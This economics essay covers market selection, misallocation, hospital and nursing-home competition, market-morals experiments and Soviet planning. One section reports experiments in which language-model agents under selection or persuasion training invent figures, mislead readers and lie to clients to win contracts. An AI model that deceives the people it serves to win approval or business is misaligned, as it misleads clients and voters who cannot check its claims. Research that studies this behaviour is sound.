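An economy can also lose output because the wrong firms are large. For example, one of two identical firms might have political connections and borrow from a state bank at 5%, while the other pays a moneylender 15%. Each would borrow until its last dollar of capital earned just enough to cover the interest. Moving $1 million of capital from the first firm to the second would then raise yearly output by about $100,000 without any new technology.

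Hsieh and Klenow (2008) made this idea measurable in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*. In their model, an efficient plant that faces no obstacles expands and its price falls until it earns the same revenue per unit of input as every other plant in the industry. Any remaining gaps in that revenue show that something is holding some plants back or propping others up. They applied the model to surveys of 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms a year from 1998 to 2005 and about 40,000 Indian plants a year from 1987 to 1994. They estimated that if the gaps shrank to the size found in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

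Chinese state-owned firms had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them open. Their share of firms in the data fell from 29% in 1998 to 8% in 2005. China's potential gain from moving resources between firms also shrank over those years, and the narrowing gap between state firms and the rest accounts for 39% of that decline.

Data on plant closures provide weaker evidence of strong selection. In China and the United States, a plant whose revenue productivity was lower by a factor of 2.7 was only 1.1 percentage points more likely to close. In India the figure was 1.9 points. Errors in the data make the measured link weaker than the true one, and some of the worst plants may have closed before they appeared in any survey. But if the true effect is anywhere near this size, closure does little to weed out bad plants, and selection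 must happen mostly through good plants growing faster.

Economists have since criticized the estimates for China and India, mainly over the data. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the version of the US Census of Manufactures that economists normally use with what the plants had originally reported. Census staff edit implausible answers and fill in missing ones. Measured allocative efficiency, meaning how close an industry comes to the output it could get from the same inputs, was about five times higher in the cleaned data than in the original reports for 2002 and 2007, and fifty times higher for 2012. Some of America's apparent lead over India may therefore be due to data cleaning.

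Klenow returned to the problem with Bils and Ruane in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2020). Their correction relies on how plants grow. Suppose a plant's true revenue is $100 and its books wrongly add a fixed $50. When its true revenue and inputs both grow by 10%, its recorded revenue rises from $150 to $160, or only 6.7%. So if recorded revenue grows more slowly than inputs at plants with high recorded revenue per unit of input, much of those plants' apparent lead is probably measurement error. The correction cut the estimated potential gains from reallocation by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. It can't detect errors that grow in proportion to the plant, so the true share of error may be higher.

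Ecuador's government awards some construction contracts by lottery, so winners get extra demand regardless of how well they are run. In *Misallocation in Firm Production*, Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2026) used tax records to follow about 9,000 firms through more than 18,000 of these draws. If some firms turned an extra dollar of inputs into much more output than others did, the economy would gain by moving inputs to them. On average, winners' sales rose 1.15 times as much as their costs, and this ratio varied little from firm to firm, so the estimated loss from misallocation was 1.6%. Under the common assumption that doubling every input doubles every firm's output, the same data implied a loss of 66%.

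That very large difference depends on one assumption. Builders bidding for small public contracts in Ecuador are very different from Chinese state steelworks, and the result doesn't prove that misallocation in China was small. But it does weaken the case for treating wide gaps in company accounts as proof that inefficient firms are surviving, because firms that work in different ways will have different accounts even if none of them wastes anything.

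### What happened when planned economies opened up

Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta (2013), in *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity*, preferred a measure that comes closer to selection itself. They ask whether the more productive firms in an industry are also the larger ones. An industry's productivity is the average over its firms, weighted by each firm's share of the workers, and it splits into two parts:

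industry productivity = simple average across firms + covariance of size and productivity

If two firms make 10 and 20 units per worker and each employs half the workers, the industry makes 15 units per worker and the covariance term is zero. If the more productive firm employs 80% of the workers, the industry makes 18 units per worker and the covariance term is 3. This term relates firms' productivity to their size, so it reflects the results of past selection or a planner's decisions. Price's equation also uses a covariance, but between a trait and growth, to describe how fast selection is happening.

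The figures below come from manufacturing firms and are in logarithms. The American value of 0.51 means output per worker is about 50% higher than it would be if workers were spread across firms at random.

| Country | Covariance term, average for 1993–2001 | Change from 1993–96 to 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.51 | +0.09 (1992 to 1997) |
| Netherlands | 0.30 | +0.11 |
| Germany | 0.28 | +0.14 |
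| France | 0.24 | no figure |
| Hungary | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| United Kingdom | 0.15 | +0.06 |
| Slovenia | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| Romania | −0.03 | +0.25 |

When the formerly planned economies began moving to markets, their covariance between factory size and productivity was near zero or negative, so larger factories were generally no more productive than smaller ones. This is what one would expect where planners had set factory sizes and the state covered losses (economists call the expectation of such rescues a soft budget constraint). Within a few years the covariance rose in all three countries, and it rose more in Romania than anywhere else in the table.

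This is about as close as company data come to showing selection begin. It isn't conclusive, because Germany's figure rose nearly as much as Slovenia's without any comparable reform in those years. The measure is also based on revenue per worker, so a firm that bought new machines or acquired a monopoly would look more productive. It also doesn't distinguish between bad factories closing and good ones hiring.

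How a government makes it easier for such factories to close matters to the people who work in them. *No Country for Dying Firms* (Chatterjee, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if India removed different barriers that keep failing firms open. Making it cheaper to dismiss workers would raise output but reduce employment, while removing the direct obstacles to closing a firm would raise both. Removing those obstacles before making dismissals cheaper would preserve jobs and still improve efficiency, so in this case the trade-off between efficiency and welfare depends partly on the order of the reforms.

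Selection can also weaken again. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, collected data from 19 European countries and found that job reallocation, the rate at which firms create and destroy jobs, had fallen in every one of them since 2000. The decline appears across most sectors and firm sizes, and young firms now employ a smaller share of workers. Firms also adjust their workforces less than they used to when their productivity changes. In Price's equation, this means the covariance between productivity and growth has shrunk, as it seems to have in the United States. So selection for productivity has weakened in rich market economies during a period when most people would say competition had become fiercer.

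### English hospitals under two sets of rules

None of this shows how competition affects the people a firm serves. England's National Health Service provides an unusually good comparison for that question, because it introduced competition among its hospitals twice and paid them differently each time.

In the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals and negotiated the price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, both while the government encouraged competition and after it stopped. The paper used deaths after heart attacks because hospitals can't easily turn such patients away. While competition was encouraged, hospitals with many rivals had higher death rates but shorter waiting times. The buyers could see how long patients waited, but nobody published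 hospital death rates until 1999. Propper and her colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut back on aspects of care the buyers couldn't see in order to shorten waiting times.

In an earlier comparison, *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) found an effect in the same direction, which they judged small. The main doubt about both studies is that hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where patients and staffing differ and may have been changing for reasons unrelated to competition.

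From 2006, patients could choose among several hospitals, and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared heart attack deaths in more and less competitive areas before and after the reform. After the reform, the death rate fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used a similar design and found that where the hospital market was 10% less concentrated, heart attack deaths fell by about 3%. Patients also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

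Allyson Pollock and colleagues objected in *The Lancet* (2011) that heart attack patients don't choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them there. Choice therefore couldn't have caused the fall in deaths, they argued, and city hospitals may have adopted better heart treatments earlier. The usual answer is that heart attack deaths indicate how well the whole hospital is run, and that a hospital competing for hip and cataract patients has to improve its management generally. That argument is plausible but indirect, and better evidence comes from planned heart bypass operations, for which patients do choose their hospital. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (2016), in *Free to Choose?*, found that after the reform these patients became more responsive to differences in hospitals' clinical quality, and that deaths fell modestly as a result.

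The second reform turned out as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts for fixed prices. The first fits less well, because prices could move and competition should therefore have had no effect. But the model requires that buyers can see deaths, and the buyers of the 1990s could not.

Public hospitals rarely close, so almost none of the change in either period can have come from closures. The same hospitals behaved differently. Competition can therefore harm or help people long before it drives any hospital out of business.

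### Emissions tests and nursing homes

Fixed prices and well-informed buyers can also produce terrible results when the buyers want something that harms other people. In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions, and regulation limits what they may charge. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. Garages that failed a car were also more likely to lose the customer if other garages were nearby. New garages used leniency to get established.

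Garages are not located at random, so they may cluster where people own cleaner cars or have repairs done before the test. But the pattern of lost customers is hard to explain that way. That pattern is also the closest this evidence comes to a pure case of the selection argument, because a strict garage loses business to a lenient one by doing its job. Alexander's fish farmers suffer from their own pollution, whereas a garage owner who fails a dirty car bears all of the lost business and gets almost none of the benefit of cleaner air.

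Nursing home customers do want good care but have trouble judging it, since many residents are frail or confused and their families see only part of the day. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to resell them at a profit. Simply comparing death rates would mislead, because the homes admitted healthier patients after a purchase. The study therefore used the fact that people tend to pick a home near where they live, so whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm sorts patients somewhat at random. By this method, private equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by 11%. The homes also employed fewer nursing staff and complied less well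 with care standards.

The method assumes that living near such a home affects a patient's chances only by influencing which home they enter. It also measures the effect on people who choose by distance, and families who search farther away may fare better. More importantly for the selection argument, a buyout changes a home's owner but not the number of competitors. It increases the pressure to profit from care, and takeovers are one way competition for capital affects firms that face little competition for customers. Medicare paid for a patient's stay whether or not the ward had enough nurses, so the new owners could cut nurses without losing the payment.

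In each of these industries, sellers provided more of what buyers could see and what the payment rewarded, and cut back on the rest. English hospitals improved waiting times in the 1990s and survival after 2006, though doctors and nurses presumably cared no more about their patients in the second period. Better information would probably help in nursing homes, and England's published death rates suggest that it can. It would not improve emissions tests, because drivers already know what they are buying. To fix those, the state would have to change who pays the garage, or send inspectors with cars that should fail.

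## Controlled experiments with people and with language models

Comparisons of garages or nursing homes always leave some doubt about what caused the differences between them, because nobody assigns them to neighbourhoods at random. In a laboratory, the experimenter can randomly assign people to trade in a market or to make the same choice alone. The two groups therefore start out alike, although the market lasts only about an hour and the stakes are small.

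### The price of a mouse

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. Its 787 participants in Bonn could either take money or save the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

Some participants chose between taking €10 and saving the mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20. If a pair agreed, both took their shares and the mouse died; otherwise they got nothing and the mouse lived. A third group traded in a larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013).

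Of the people deciding alone, 45.9% took the €10. In the two-person market, 26 of 36 sellers (72.2%) were willing to accept €10 or less. In the larger market the figure was 75.9%, and prices fell as trading went on. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In *Social responsibility in market interaction*, Irlenbusch and Saxler quote Falk and Szech's three explanations: traders can share the guilt, they see what other people are willing to do, and a market directs attention to money.

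Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, counted dead mice instead of willing sellers and found almost no difference between the two conditions. In the individual condition 45.9% of the mice died, and in the two-person market 47.7% did. The two measures differ because the market ran for ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he or she would take in any round, but only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment.

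Falk and Szech argued that the death rate in the market was still higher than unchanged morals would explain. A trade takes two people, so if morals were unchanged, they expected only 45.9% of 45.9%, or about 21%, of pairs to agree. Breyer and Weimann pointed out that this figure is too low, because one very willing partner can make up for a reluctant one. For example, a seller content with €4 can trade with a buyer who insists on €15. Breyer and Weimann also thought the market and non-market labels were the wrong way round, since most shoppers face a fixed price rather than bargaining, as when they decide whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate.

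*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) makes a more damaging criticism. Falk and Szech had compared a single private decision with ten rounds of trading, so either the market or the repetition could have caused the difference. Bartling and his colleagues varied the two separately. Their participants in Zurich could either take a share of 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share of participants who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

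| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition accounts for nearly all of the change. Counting each person's typical choice over the ten rounds, rather than the least generous one, changes the shares in the right-hand column to 57.1% and 56.6%. About 60% of the people who decided ten times without a market changed their price at least once. In their most generous round, they were no more selfish than people who had decided only once. Some may have treated one generous decision as permission for a selfish one later, which psychologists call moral licensing, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

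People in business make decisions repeatedly, and the repetition may cause their standards to slip. The same would be true of a civil servant or a factory manager under a central plan.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

In these markets each person could trade only once, so anyone who refused prevented some harm. A passenger who gives up a cheap flight may prevent nothing, because somebody else takes the seat. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested how much this matters. Each trade in their experiment cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. They compared three markets, and counted how many people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm:

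- 16% did so where each person could trade one unit.
- 32% did so in a scaled-up market where each could trade three.
- 83% did so where any single trader could serve the whole market.

Participants in the last of these markets traded as much as if nobody had cared about the vaccines. Yet participants in all three markets considered the trades about equally inappropriate, so those in the last market still held their standards but had stopped acting on them.

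People traded heavily mainly because they believed that refusing would change nothing. Selection could also explain heavy trading, because where trade is unlimited, a few unscrupulous people can take over the business that others turn down, and the total then depends on their morals alone. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who all had close to the median level of moral concern, and who knew it. These groups traded just as heavily. In a further test, participants who learned that earlier traders had been active traded more themselves.

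This effect is worse for human welfare than selection would be, because it is immediate. Ordinary people abandoned their scruples within a session, before anybody had gone out of business. Dewatripont and Tirole's doctor, who refuses to prescribe useless antibiotics, might also give in if she believed the patient would get them from another doctor. But a law that binds everybody should work quickly too, because it removes both the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway and the competitive disadvantage of refusing.

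Ziegler and colleagues also gave people who decided alone as many rounds as the traders, and still found some erosion in the one-unit market. This conflicts with the Zurich result, so it is still unclear whether simple bargaining has a small effect or none.

### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

Sellers can keep their scruples if customers will pay more for harmless products. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which sellers could produce cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless product, and it sold at a higher price. In an earlier version, Bartling and Weber (2013) call this preference "robust and persistent". FORRT, a replication database, lists one successful replication, from 2019, in which the results differed little whether the harm fell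 on one person or was spread over many.

Buyers were still less considerate in the market than people making a similar choice individually. Ziegler and colleagues found an average gap of 14 percentage points in the Swiss sample, though it was not statistically significant in every analysis. According to a Tinbergen Institute seminar summary (2014), Chinese and Swiss participants showed equal concern outside the market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. The same competitive rules therefore led to different conduct in two groups with apparently similar values, perhaps because people expected different things of one another.

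In the earlier notation, the higher price raises b, the benefit a firm gets back from acting scrupulously, but only if buyers can tell which products come from scrupulous firms. The experimenters gave buyers that information, but nursing homes mostly don't.

### Forty-five designs for one question

A single experimental design is weak evidence when results are this sensitive to detail. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked research teams to submit experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 submissions and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants across them.

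Taken together, the experiments showed a small harmful effect of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would shift about 5 people in 100 on a yes-or-no choice that normally splits people evenly. The gap in the mouse experiment's two-person market was 26 in 100.

Results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single experiment. With about 400 participants per experiment, that error is around 0.1 standard deviations, so the effects were spread by about 0.16 around an average of about −0.1. If the effects follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of reasonable designs would find that competition improves behaviour. Honest researchers who each ran one experiment could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

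The size of the average effect matters more for the selection argument than its direction. The effect is small, which gives little support to the idea that competing by itself makes people behave much worse. But none of the 45 experiments could show what happens when the more ruthless competitors multiply.

### Selection among software agents

Experimenters can study selection directly with language models, because they can delete an agent that goes bankrupt and copy one that prospers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of twenty agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

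In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. A new agent took its place, using the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, reworded by the model.

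Nobody told the agents how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were correct. They also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan around the rule. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
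| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral: no payments, random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there penalised correct answers. The model gets long multiplications right mainly by writing out the steps, and the steps cost money. Prompts that survived in this market contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line. It was nearly as high (0.78) in the neutral condition, so the link comes from the model rather than from either market. Accuracy is thus a correlated trait, like the number of workers per machine in Alchian's example.

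Pilgrim and colleagues used the neutral condition to check whether rewording alone changes the agents. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of others, also picked at random. Accuracy still rose to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but rewording may well tend to make prompts longer and more careful. If so, the other markets should be compared with the neutral condition's last round rather than with the starting point. Selection then raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, rather than 57, in the market with fines, and lowered it by 57, rather than 27, in the market that charged for tokens.

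The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent facing fines loses 215 units in an average round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. It breaks even at 80% accuracy, which the survivors comfortably exceeded. An agent paying for tokens breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average was still 160 at the end, so agents kept failing. About two of the twenty agents went bankrupt each round, and in eight of the ten runs every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. No industry in the company data replaces its firms nearly this fast.

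Pilgrim and colleagues did not try a market that charges for both tokens and errors, but their averages suggest what might happen in one. The careful agents of the first market used 283 more tokens per answer than the hasty agents of the second, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If the fine for an error is F, care saves an average of 0.84 × F in fines per answer and adds 283 in token charges. The careful agents would therefore lose less money than the hasty ones if the fine were above about 337. In practice agents might evolve some compromise between the two, but the calculation has the same form as the comparison of b and k, with the fine making the agent bear the customer's loss.

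Real customers would often notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The result applies best to work that nobody checks, such as advice the client can't judge or safety inspections that rarely find anything.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the paper that Language Log discussed, El and Zou (2025) applied similar pressure through training. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

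A model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different short biographies, who chose the version they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winner. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then searched new texts for misleading sales claims and for numbers that did not appear in the source. El and Zou counted such numbers as disinformation.

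| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, though from a low base in sales. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, but that is only about four more in 1,024, and the model hardly sold any better. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had said at least 78. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer numbers, so winning approval doesn't always involve more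 deception, and the link between the two differs from model to model.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. In a test with people, 56.2% of 925 choices favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions, so the persuasive gains carried over to human readers, at least for sales. But nobody bought anything, so the test did not measure harm to buyers from false claims, such as describing a case as silicone when it is made of something else.

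Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents rewrite their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o picks one based only on their statements. In one of the fifty scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget, and the client is instructed to check whether a bidder has promised to do so.

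After a session, the agent reviewed its performance and revised its instructions once. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose for all six models that had received no instruction about deception. For Qwen3-Max, it rose from 52% to 68%, while the success rate rose from 8% to 44%. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, while the success rate rose from 6% to 48%. Deception was common even before the revision, when between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false statement.

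The success rates are hard to interpret. Before the revisions, the bidders in both positions together won fewer than a tenth of the contests on average, although the client was instructed to pick a winner each time. Ying and colleagues also describe deception as evolutionarily stable, but a single revision can't establish this, because a stable strategy must withstand alternatives over many generations. In a smaller test, agents were advised to win without lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, though roughly 40% of turns under this advice still contained a falsehood. The experiment does show that agents rewarded only for persuading a client who cannot check their claims will tend to lie more, as we would expect from the honey market.

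### Reputation, law and time

A client who hires the slower developer will learn about the delay after two weeks, but the bidding experiment ends before then. Suppose a contract is worth $1,000 in profit and a lie raises a bidder's chance of winning it from 10% to 50%. Lying then gains the bidder an average of $400 a bid. If every client who hires a liar finds out, the bidder bears the cost of discovery in half of its bids, so lying stops being profitable once that cost exceeds $800. Losing one repeat order of the same value would be enough. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation, which could reverse their result in trades with regular customers. Reputation would have less effect where the harm takes years to appear or falls on strangers.

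El and Zou's experiment also leaves out legal penalties. They based their test for misleading sales claims on the American statute against deceptive trade practices, so a company that published the flagged pitches could face legal action, but their trained models faced no penalty. An outside rule did interfere once, when they tried to repeat the work on GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's service refused to train it for the election task, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Ziegler and colleagues cite a laboratory market experiment by Riehm and others in which human traders often punished immoral trading when given the opportunity.

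Short experiments can mislead in either direction, because they stop before reputations form and before a small advantage has had time to spread. The direction of change can also depend on which model the agents use. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who ran a giving game for ten generations and let the more successful half of the agents survive each generation. Generosity increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5.

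Finally, everyone in these experiments gets their money from the experimenter. In a whole economy, customers' money has to come from within the economy, and the people harmed may be its workers, voters or soldiers, who can strike, change the law or leave.

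## Command economies: growth and efficiency

The Soviet Union was the longest-running example of an economy with little selection among firms. From the first five-year plan in 1928 until the late 1980s, the state almost never closed a factory for losing money. If market selection keeps producers efficient, Soviet factories should have fallen behind those in market economies.

### From Gosplan to the factory

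Party leaders first chose priorities, such as more steel or more tanks. Gosplan, the state planning commission, turned these into provisional output targets for the coming year, and each industrial ministry divided its targets among the enterprises it ran. The enterprises replied with lists of the materials, machines and workers they would need. Factory directors bargained for low targets and generous supplies. Ministry officials expected this, so they raised the targets and trimmed the lists, then bargained with Gosplan in the same way on behalf of the whole ministry.

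Gosplan checked the requests with material balances, tables showing in tonnes or other physical units where a product would come from and where it would go. Suppose the country can make 100 million tonnes of steel and has 2 million in stock, but the requests come to 110 million, leaving planners 8 million tonnes short. They could order more steel, but that takes more coal, more coal takes more mining machinery, and mining machinery takes steel, so correcting one balance upsets several others. Planners had only months to settle many balances and usually traced these effects only a step or two. It was quicker to tell factories to use less steel in each machine, or to cut deliveries to low-priority users, often the makers of consumer goods.

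The finished plan had the force of law. Supply officials matched each factory with its suppliers and issued certificates for set quantities. A factory could not buy steel without one, even if it had the money. Managers earned bonuses mainly for meeting the output target. According to Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002), planners could control only a handful of basic products in physical units, so they set most targets as the total value of output at official prices. A manager could therefore get closer to his target by launching a "new" product and bargaining for a higher price.

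Each stage removed something that market selection needs. In a market, the better of two shirt factories can cut its price, win customers, buy more cloth and build a second plant. Under the plan, the target limited how many shirts it made and the certificate limited how much cloth it got. Customers could not switch suppliers, the state took the factory's profit, and no outsider could start a rival. Factories still grew at different rates, but their growth depended on the ministry's priorities and the director's bargaining skill, and only sometimes on how well he ran the factory.

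### Why directors held back

A factory that beat its target earned a bonus and then got a higher target, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make at most 110 tonnes a year and has a target of 100. The director gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 50 for each extra tonne. If he makes 110 tonnes, he collects 1,500 roubles, but planners then raise the next year's target to 110. After that, a single late delivery loses him the whole bonus. If this happens every other year, he averages 500 roubles a year. A director who beats his target by one tonne each year earns 1,050 roubles a year for ten years.

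The best-known attempt to escape the ratchet began at the Shchekino chemical works in 1967. Planners let the factory shed workers and divide their wages among those who stayed, as long as it met its output targets. Harrison reports that within three years the workforce had shrunk by about 15% and output per worker had more than doubled. But once the factory had revealed how few people it needed, planners gained nothing by keeping their promise, so they confiscated its savings. Bonuses disappeared, and by the early 1980s the plant was failing. By then officials listed 11,000 enterprises as users of the Shchekino system, but most used it only on paper.

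Directors had little to gain from profits and little to fear from losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the second condition the soft budget constraint, and developed the idea in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A small shop has a hard constraint because it cannot go on spending more than it earns, owns or can repay. A firm's constraint is soft if someone else, usually the state, covers its overspending and its managers count on that help. The help can be an open subsidy, a tax that officials reduce on request, a loan that nobody expects the firm to repay, or an official price that rises to cover whatever the firm has spent.

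Expecting a rescue does more damage than the rescue itself. A director who expects help has little reason to refuse an expensive input or a doubtful project, and good reason to spend his time lobbying the ministry. Firms' demand for materials becomes almost unlimited, which causes shortages. The shortages lead firms to hoard, which makes the shortages worse. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later found in the accounts of Hungarian state firms that profits before taxes and subsidies had little connection with profits afterwards.

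Governments find it hard to stop such rescues even when they want to. In a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995), a funder learns that a project is bad only after paying for its first stage. Suppose each stage costs 10 million roubles and the finished project will be worth 12 million. The project as a whole loses 8 million, but once the first 10 million is spent, the second stage brings in 2 million more than it costs, so the funder pays for it. Directors can foresee this and propose bad projects. Soviet ministries had another reason to keep every factory open, because they needed its output to meet their own targets. Harrison states that they never closed a factory for being obsolete or for having a wage bill that left no surplus.

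### Could planners have known enough?

Economists were already arguing in the 1920s over whether planning could work even if managers were honest and obedient. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the machines and materials would have no market in which to price them. For example, planners might have to choose between building a railway through a mountain, which uses a lot of steel and explosives, and building it around the mountain, which uses more labour and land. They can count tonnes and hours, but without prices they cannot tell which route takes less away from other uses.

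Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that prices only have to be numbers that reflect scarcity. A planning board could announce them and tell managers to use the cheapest method of production, expanding output until the last unit cost as much as its price. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. Markets also reach prices by trial and error, so Lange saw no reason why a socialist economy should do worse.

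In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge planners need, such as which machines are idle this week, is scattered among people who often can't put it into a report. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere save tin without having to know why it is scarce. He had already objected to Lange's scheme on the grounds that nobody knows the cheapest method of production in advance. Producers discover it because rivals with cheaper methods threaten to take their customers. Lange's board could copy a market's prices, but his scheme lacked rivals who would put producers under this pressure.

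No Soviet government tried Lange's scheme, so the Soviet record cannot settle this argument. Officials left prices unchanged for years at a time, and even the 1965 reforms, which were meant to make managers care about profit, included no way to close enterprises that kept losing money.

### The growth record

Growth accounting separates the growth that additional inputs explain from growth in total factor productivity:

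productivity growth = output growth − weighted growth of capital, labour and land

In 1980–85, for example, Soviet capital grew 6.3% a year and labour 0.7%. Capital has a weight of 0.33 and labour 0.62, and farmland hardly changed, so total inputs grew about 2.5% a year. Output grew only 2.0% a year, so productivity fell 0.5% a year. The figures below, in per cent a year, come from Gur Ofer's 1987 survey, as reported in Allen (2001), *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*.

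| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Most Soviet growth came from capital. Investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s and well over 30% by the 1960s, but the return on this investment became very poor. By Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union invested 39% of its output between 1973 and 1987, and income per head grew 1.0% a year. Seven East Asian market economies invested 25% on average, and their income per head grew 5.1% a year.

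Soviet statisticians reported much faster growth than anyone else found, partly because managers exaggerated their output and passed off price rises as new products. For the 1950s, the official growth rate was 10.2% a year. The Russian economist Grigorii Khanin estimated 7.2%, and the CIA, which rebuilt the Soviet accounts on Western lines, estimated 5.2%. For 1980–85, the three figures were 3.5%, 0.6% and 1.8%, so all three series show a severe slowdown. Estimates of the level of income differ much more. Harrison lists figures for the 1980s that range from 12% to 57% of American income per head, depending largely on how much is deducted for shoddy goods and empty shops.

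Estimates of Soviet productivity growth are just as uncertain. Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts it at 0.6% a year in the 1930s and 2.8% in the 1950s, while Ofer's figures for the two decades are nearly equal. Part of the growth in the 1950s was also recovery from the war, since Soviet output did not return to its pre-war path until the 1970s.

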